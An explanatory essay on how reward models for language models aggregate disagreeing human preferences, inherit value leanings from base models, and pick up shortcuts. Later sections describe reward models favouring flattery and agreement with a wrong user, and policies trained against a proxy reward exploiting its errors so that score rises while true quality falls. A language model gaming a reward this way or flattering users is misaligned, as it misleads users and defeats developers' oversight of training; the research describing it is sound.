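In one example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college. Students from poorer families need to hear about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme, while richer students would rather read about something else. Suppose a fifth of the users are poor and gain 10 points of benefit from the information, while the others lose 1 point. Showing it to everyone gives an average benefit of 1.2 points per user. But 80% of the choices go against it, so the reward model learns to score it lower. If the prompt mentioned family income, that context would no longer be hidden from the reward model, which could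 learn to score the two cases differently.

An answer's Borda score is also the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's ranking. A poor student can rank the answer with the grant information first, but this raises its score by the same amount however much depends on that information. The same limit stops a small group with extreme views from dominating by feeling strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be good.

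Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. If people's valuations vary independently around the average, with the same distribution for every answer, then the fitted scores provably rank the answers by average utility (a number for how good an answer is for a person). The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others do. In one simulation, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half of the people value it at twice its number and half value it at zero, so the average is still the option's own number. Yet the option at 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, so it ranks level with an option that everyone values at 0.4.

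They also prove that every algorithm that sees only single choices by unidentified people ranks average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then treats choosing a policy as a two-player game. Each player submits a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself.

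Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this reproduces a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the colour example, the equilibrium is to answer "blue" every time, because blue beats each of the others 60 to 40. If majorities instead form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red by the same margin, the equilibrium is to give each colour a third of the time. A reward model would have to score the three equally, and small chance differences in training would then push the policy towards one of them. Green's presence no longer affects the contest between red and blue. Exact duplicates don't change the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates still can.

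Maura-Rivero and colleagues found in controlled experiments that the method followed majorities more reliably than standard RLHF. This is a benefit only if the majority should win. The two people who ranked blue last now get blue every time, and the students who need the Pell Grant do no better than before.

### How much average welfare pooling can cost

Majorities and averages can come apart, so it helps to choose one standard and measure the loss against it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, choose average utility. They assume that each person's utility $u$ for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to a private Bradley-Terry model:

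$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(s\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

Here $s$ measures how sharply people choose. At $s = 1$, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and at $s = 5$ more than 99% of the time. To measure a training method's distortion, we divide the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The distortion is the largest value this ratio takes across all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of it.

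An example shows why the data can't reveal average utility. Suppose 32% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 68% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.2. With $s = 5$, the first group nearly always picks the special answer, while the second group picks against it only 73% of the time, because its preference is weaker. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.32 and each of the others has 0.14, but the pooled choices don't show which answer is special. With many answers to choose from, any method has to guess, and it will probably pick one whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.3.

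If the second group's stake shrinks towards zero, and the first group shrinks to match, the ratio rises to

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

At $s = 5$ this is 2.53, so if each person supplies one comparison, every training method can lose a factor of about 2.5 in the worst case. At $s = 1$ it is only 1.08.

Noise in people's choices helps because it lets the data reflect how strongly they prefer an answer. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer A, by 0.05, and 49% prefer B by a full point. If everyone always picked the answer they liked better, A would win 51% of the choices, and the data wouldn't show how much more the others cared. With noisy choices at $s = 5$, A wins only 29%, because people with a mild preference often pick the other answer. In the older theory of voting, where people choose without noise, the Borda count has unlimited distortion.

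Gölz and colleagues then work out how standard RLHF and Nash learning compare with the unavoidable loss.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on drift from the starting policy | Worse than the minimum, at most its square (6.4 at $s = 5$) | The minimum (2.53 at $s = 5$) |
| Limited drift | Can grow exponentially with $s$ | The minimum |
| Limited drift, pairs not drawn independently | No limit at any $s$ | The minimum |

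The exponential loss occurs only under particular conditions. Suppose there are three answers, and 2.5% of people value B at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. On average A is worth nearly eight times as much as B (0.195 against 0.025), and 71% of people would choose A over B at $s = 5$. But suppose almost all the comparisons involve C, perhaps because C is typical of another model whose answers fill the dataset. B beats C in 3.1% of comparisons and A beats it in 3.0%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting policy almost never writes C, and the penalty for drifting from that policy keeps C rare, then training mainly affects the balance between A and B, and it favors B. With a smaller minority and $s = 10$, A can be worth over 600 times as much as B on average and still get the lower score.

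This example is fragile. The scores of A and B differ by only about 0.04, so the developer has to optimize very strongly to make the policy settle on B. C scores 3.4 points higher than either, so the starting policy must almost never produce C, or the same optimization would make it settle on C instead. The theorem gives no reason to think that real training runs look like this. It shows that Nash learning has a general guarantee that standard RLHF lacks.

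Average utility is itself a debatable standard. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it using widely accepted axioms, but concedes that its utilities are for definite outcomes, while the theorem based on those axioms concerns gambles. Averages also ignore how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. One comparison per person doesn't provide the information needed to act on that preference, because an even split can occur both when everyone is indifferent and when two equal groups strongly disagree.

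A method can also do well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) likewise goes beyond the total loss to examine which people or groups cause losses for which others.

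### Two defences of standard training

Two papers offer explanations for why chatbots trained with standard RLHF work as well as they do, even though the method can go this wrong. Each explanation depends on an assumption that fails in the worst cases.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting policy writes. Their paper shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the one it revisits. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. Let $B$ be a limit on the logarithm of how much more or less common any answer is in the comparison data than in the starting policy. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion then grows roughly as $s \times B$. If the two distributions match, it grows in proportion to $s$, which is the best any method can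 do apart from a constant factor. The paper's summary for general readers concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ.

In the example with A, B and C, the mismatch is very large because C dominates the comparisons but the policy hardly ever produces it. The mismatch stays small when developers collect new comparisons from their latest policy, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, but it may be larger when they train on a public dataset of other models' answers. The result also doesn't reduce the unavoidable loss. Even with a perfect match, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below 2.53 at $s = 5$, and an unspecified constant factor could make the guarantee for standard RLHF considerably weaker.

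The other defence concerns majorities. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assumes one label per pair of answers, because companies usually pay for only one. Each recorded share is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score is the number of rivals it beat. An answer that beat all its rivals in the recorded labels therefore gets the highest score. The paper proves that, under this assumption, reward modelling always ranks such an answer first and recovers the whole majority ranking whenever the labels contain one.

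This is correct, but the "majority" here is a single label. If the judge for each pair is picked at random, separately, from the five people in the colour example, red always beats green. Red beats both other colours 40% of the time, blue does so 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. So the theorem holds in every case, yet red comes first more often than blue, which most people prefer. If one person judges all three pairs, as when a labeller ranks a whole set of answers, blue comes first 60% of the time. When a network learns from thousands of similar prompts labelled by different people, it presumably averages their choices across prompts, which gives the Borda result again.

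Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels, and warn that it may disappear if companies start collecting several labels per pair. They propose taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the results, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. Blue then wins two, red one and green none. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already reduce their labels to majority votes, usually on the grounds that dissent is noise. This respects majorities but treats a 51% preference the same as a unanimous one.

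Xiao and colleagues also question whether a chatbot should always give the most popular answer. They suggest that if three people in five prefer one answer, the chatbot might give it 60% of the time and the other answer 40%. Standard reward modelling can reproduce these proportions if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, but they show that when it doesn't, the method fails a stronger requirement of fairness between groups.

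### Recovering the disagreement

A reward model can at least indicate where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer, either as an average and a spread or as probabilities for a set of fixed values. They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained on the mixture without labels showing which quality each rater had judged, so the raters' instructions became the hidden context.

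They used the spreads to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves and how much comes from hidden context. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the mixture. Comparisons can't determine the overall scale of the averages and spreads, but these percentages don't depend on that scale.

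They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer ("jailbreaks") and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
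| Distributional, fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, and the model did slightly worse than the standard one when judged by its average. The improvement came from scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. That rule is sensible for safety, but in the Pell Grant case it could suppress the information that a minority needs, because an answer that divides people scores low at the bottom of its range. The experiment also tested only the reward models' rankings, without training a policy on them.

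A spread also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. The method draws the two answers' scores independently, so it can't represent the same people loving one answer and hating the other. To learn that, the developer needs more than one comparison from each person. In the earlier population where every pair split 50 to 50, if each person compared the special answer with two different rivals, 36% would choose it both times. Only 25% would if everyone were tossing coins, so the difference would reveal the hidden camp. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for preferences over three answers instead of two.

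Rankings like those OpenAI collected in 2022 already record several choices by the same person, but splitting them into separate pairs discards the link between those choices. Collecting more comparisons from each person therefore helps only if the training method uses that link. Gölz and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons per person does not lower the minimum distortion of standard RLHF or Nash learning.

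Several methods do preserve differences between people. Some group the raters, by demographics or by their patterns of choice, and fit a reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't group raters, but looks for a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed shares. In the colour example, two models match all three shares exactly, which no single set of scores can do. One ranks red first and has a weight of 40%, and the other ranks blue first and has a weight of 60%. But a set of models that fits the shares doesn't prove that matching groups of people exist, because an even split could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from one group that is indifferent.

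Personalised reward models, such as the one by Barreto and colleagues with its separate weights for each user, go all the way to individuals. They recover where a person stands on the differences that the earlier raters displayed. Someone whose priorities lie outside that range will be matched to the nearest available mixture. (How well such models predict individual choices is a matter for benchmarks, which a later section covers.)

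If each user has a separate score, some disagreements don't need to be settled. If one person likes red and another likes blue, each can have their colour. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite proposals to limit it. Separate scores don't resolve disputes about answers that affect other people. Whether a chatbot should help a user write a cruel message about a colleague can't depend only on that user's score. For requests like that, the developer still needs one standard and a way to combine the views of people who disagree about it.

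## What fills the gaps between the comparisons

However many people a developer recruits, their comparisons cover almost none of the answers a reward model has to score. The public Skywork preference dataset, which many leading open reward models rely on, has about 77,000 comparisons and so at most about 154,000 different answers. Google's Gemma language models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols), so a single question has more possible one-token replies than the whole dataset has answers, and about 65 billion possible two-token replies.

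A reward model can score any of them because most of it comes from a base model, the pretrained language model that developers start from. This part of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and a new final layer computes the score as a weighted sum:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Training on comparisons sets the weights $w$ and usually adjusts the layers underneath. But those layers start with what the base model learned from its pretraining text. Two answers with similar values of $h$ get similar scores, even if no rater has seen either. Training can also add weight to features that only correlated with winning, such as length.

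### Scoring a whole vocabulary

One-word answers are few enough that a reward model can score all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four of the models were built on Gemma and six on Meta's Llama.

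One developer trained two of the models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) also near the top. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

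Both models also ranked some terms for minority groups near the bottom, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that raters rejected, so training lowered their scores even in safe contexts. This is plausible but hard to check because the training data is poorly documented.

Researchers compared ten reward models with visitors to a public website who choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The site had collected 1.8 million choices about some 7,500 items. Two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order roughly 78% of the time, while a reward model and the visitors agreed roughly 65% of the time. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Visitors ranked "Black people" around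 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a differently worded question, so their ranking can't establish which scores are correct. But these limitations don't explain why the reward models disagreed with each other. All ten got the same question and did well on the same benchmark, yet a developer who swapped one for another would train towards noticeably different scores.

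The cause was less clear from the study. Models with similar positions on the benchmark's leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly, and their base models explained only a little more of the similarity. The ten models also differed in size, developer and training data, so separating these influences required training new reward models.

### Freedom and love

A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured values across many words using a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. "Agency" covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". The team gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

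When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper calls a medium effect. They reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores regardless of the question.

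This is a difference of emphasis, since both families score love and friendship highly. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. In a second dictionary, of moral terms, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the pattern was the same whether the question asked for the best or the worst, so those three differences are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

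The team then looked for the same split in the base models. Running the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy backwards turns the difference between any two language models into a reward, the one that would have trained the first into the second:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \text{constant}$$

This measure exaggerates differences in the probabilities of tokens that both models would almost never write. If one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The stray symbol then scores almost zero, while a word with probabilities of 10% and 50% scores $0.3 \times \log 5$, or 0.48.

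In the comparison going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens in the shared vocabulary, at 0.50. A formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" was second lowest at −0.39. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size. These models had been instruction-tuned, but the agency and communion words showed the same split in the purely pretrained versions of the two small models.

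### How much data it takes to close the gap

In the controlled runs, the team trained reward models from the small Gemma and Llama models with identical comparisons and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, but some gap remained through the end of training. As the models moved closer together, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

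The team repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data shrank the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to largely remove it. But a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models persisted even at 106,000 comparisons. On the Skywork data, that gap seemed to widen.

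Even much more data may not remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Another team trained Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the models still differed strikingly. However, that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights in their own runs, so fuller training might have closed more of the gap.

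Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a mistake, because the comparisons mostly concern ordinary requests and leave the relative worth of the two nearly open. The base model determines the ranking, so a company that chooses Llama over Gemma for its speed or licence also gets Llama's ranking. This is direct evidence against the presumption, on Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's list, that a reward model's only preferences are those in the collected data. The effect on longer answers is less certain. The 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring phrases of several tokens, but nobody has shown that a chatbot trained with a Llama-based reward model gives more individualistic advice.

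### Chance differences between reward models

Reward models can disagree even when they share an architecture and a dataset. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models diverged on unfamiliar data when their base models differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. When each picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed considerably more often.

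Sharing a base model doesn't remove the problem. For *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers froze a Gemma model and trained ten separate final layers on the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a given answer averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points. A two-point change in one answer's score is enough to turn a predicted even split into an 88% majority. The gaps between the layers' scores also varied from answer to answer, whereas a constant gap would have been harmless. The comparisons constrained the scores so loosely that chance differences in training changed them substantially.

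These differences, unlike the split between Gemma and Llama, follow no pattern that a developer could predict. Averaging several reward models should reduce them, but it can't remove a leaning that all the models inherit from the same base model.

### Why inheritance is also useful

Without a base model, a network would have to learn English, arithmetic and the difference between an answer and a non-answer from the comparisons alone, which carry far too little information. Pretraining lets a rater's choice between two travel plans affect the score of a third plan written in different words or in another language.

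In the controlled runs, this happened quickly. Christian and colleagues first saved copies of the models after 1,000 steps, when training had used only about 16,000 comparisons. The top-scoring tokens for the greatest thing ever already included "Starlight" for the Gemma-based model, "imagination" and "curiosity" for the Llama-based one, and "Learning" and "Understanding" for the Qwen-based one. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly obscure characters and scraps of code. The comparisons are very unlikely to have ranked those words, but the base models already represented them in ways that made a sensible ranking easy to learn.

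The scores also depend on the question in sensible ways. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, positive words scored higher when the question asked for the greatest thing, and negative words scored higher when it asked for the worst. The models' 65% agreement with the website's visitors is modest but well above chance, and nobody had trained them for this task.

Some unwanted patterns also carry over. More common English words tended to score higher, although a word's frequency has little to do with whether it names a great thing. Once the researchers controlled for common words being more positive, much of this effect disappeared for the positive questions, but it remained in eight of the ten models for the question about the worst thing. At the end of training, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token was "ERCHANTABILITY", presumably a fragment of the legal text in software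 licences.

A reward model's sensible extrapolations and its inherited biases come from the same process. The representation that places "imagination" far above a scrap of code also determines whether "freedom" scores above "love". Extrapolation is therefore most trustworthy where nearly everyone would agree and the pretraining text reflects that agreement. It is less trustworthy on questions that divide people, where a score can reflect the base model's leaning rather than any rater's judgement.

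### Features that happen to go with winning

The comparisons can mislead a reward model too. Raters may have good reason to choose longer answers, which often contain more useful information, but a network can fit many of those choices by rewarding length itself. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues published evidence that length correlates with raters' choices in preference datasets, and length has since become the standard example of a shortcut.

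A correlation between length and reward can't show whether a reward model responds to length itself or to the information that comes with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then had the model rewrite the result without the feature, so both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

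Across reward models and language models acting as judges, the version with the added feature won more than 60% of the time. The models' choices contradicted the human majority in about 39% of cases. The features differed a great deal:

- **Lists.** The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists nearly as much, so reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs.
- **Vagueness and jargon.** Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.
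- **Length.** The models chose the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs.
- **Flattery.** Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but often for different questions, so they still disagreed on about 40% of pairs.

The training data suggests where some of this comes from. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% share corresponds to a bonus of just 0.18 points. In an ordinary comparison, a real difference in quality would easily outweigh that. But if two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus decides every choice. The experiment's percentages therefore show how consistently a feature raises the score, and much less about by how much. (Small bonuses matter more once a policy trains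 to collect them.)

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated the size of such bonuses. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every dialogue in Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons for 19 features. Two were targets that developers meant to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score when the others stayed the same.

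Before training on these comparisons, the model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Afterwards it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training largely worked as intended, though by the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.81 means an eloquent answer would still beat an equally good plain one 69% of the time. The regression can't rule out that eloquent answers were also better in ways that none of the 19 labels covered.

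The trained model still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. Raters may have gotten many of these pairs wrong. Where the model's scores contradicted the rater both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the scores matched the rater both times. But language models may also share leanings from similar pretraining text, and if they do, their agreement with each other is weak evidence against the rater. Revel and colleagues tested an old, small model with 435 million parameters, so these percentages won't carry over to current models.

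### Shortcuts in current reward models

Newer reward models have different biases from older ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model and four near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. The older model did better when the correct answer was padded, while several newer ones more often scored the short wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bonus for length and had apparently turned it into a penalty.

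All five models penalised answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the confident one usually scored higher. This extends a bias among human raters, who catch fewer errors in text that sounds authoritative.

The models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model then scored the suggested answer highest 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. Two models built on the same Llama base had rates of 31% and 58%, so factors other than the base model also have a large influence.

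Researchers also test reward models on data that contains shortcuts of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of RewardBench 2, which found that chosen answers differed from rejected ones in length, formatting and the wording of refusals. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 161.

### What debiasing removes

One remedy for a shortcut is to add training examples in which the answer that uses it is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons where neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. Further training on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. Because the method always adds the feature to the rejected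 answer, it can teach a reward model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it as intended.

It's also possible to edit a finished reward model. To find the part of $h$ that tracks length, Fein and colleagues averaged $h$ over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct ones, and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length one. They then removed that direction before computing the score:

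$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For the older model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. Average accuracy on the benchmark barely changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3% for the length edit. The method failed for agreement with the user. Any edit that made the models less likely to reward agreement with a wrong user also made them less likely to reward agreement with a right one, or had other drawbacks. This makes sense because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then part of a good answer.

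In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the final weights $w$. Their method prepares a correction for each of several features, such as length, confidence and flattery, then chooses which to apply based on which features most affect the scores on a new dataset. They compared it with two ways of retraining, using tests in which surface features tend to favour the wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy across five reward models.

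| Test | Original | Better retraining method | Edited weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

These are substantial gains, but guessing would score 50%. On the Arena test, built from real users' votes, the edit raised the models' accuracy from well below chance to about chance. The benefit carried over to training. A small Llama policy trained on edited scores was less wordy and less flattering than one trained on the original scores, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the two almost equal in quality.

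All these methods need someone to name the bias and know what an unbiased score would look like. For length this is fairly clear, since padding a correct answer shouldn't make it lose to a wrong one. There is no such standard for scoring freedom and love. Scoring them equally would also be a value judgement, and averaging Gemma's scores with Llama's would only combine the influence of two companies' pretraining data. A developer who wanted people to decide how the two should score would have to ask them, then choose how to combine their answers.

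Correcting the reward model also can't help when better answers really do tend to have an unwanted feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones didn't. Given two otherwise similar answers, four reward models built by other teams all tended to score the one without "AI" higher. But among the trained model's own answers, those that mentioned "AI" scored higher because they were better, and the more answers there were to choose from, the more often the highest-scoring one contained the word.

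## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A reward model that slightly overrates flattery does little harm when a developer uses it to compare two ordinary answers. Such errors matter much more when the developer trains a policy to raise the score, because training favors whatever scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the top-scoring answers tend to be both good and overrated.

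### How selection finds errors

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to some prompt follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score equals quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. This reward model picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, about as often as the 2022 reward models predicted labellers' choices. If we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N, that answer scores 2.5 on average, but its average quality is only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error, even though errors average zero across all the answers the policy writes.

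Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for random errors like these. If quality and error both average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Random error wastes a fixed share of the effort, but quality still rises as N grows. Quality falls only if errors are unusually large among the top-scoring answers. For example, one answer in a thousand might have a flaw that the reward model scores highly, so that the answer scores 10 when its quality is −5.

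| Answers drawn | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with the rare flaw | Quality, with the rare flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 1.53 | 3.3 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 8.0 | −2.32 |

Few random pairs contain the flaw, so it lowers the reward model's accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points. It also has little effect when choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers. Among 1,000 answers, however, at least one is flawed 63% of the time, and a flawed answer always gets the highest score. The chosen answers then score higher than ever, but their quality is worse than that of an answer picked at random.

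### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring this effect with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. Their "gold" standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's 2022 study, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimised GPT-3 policies against these proxies.

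With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Under best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

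Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long ones.

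Methods that drop the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Lambert describes the same pattern in his course on RLHF, where the training reward keeps climbing while results on other evaluations peak and then fall.

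### What 500 times the comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that in a simplified model the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

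Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the KL limit and the logarithm of the amount of data caps the gain.

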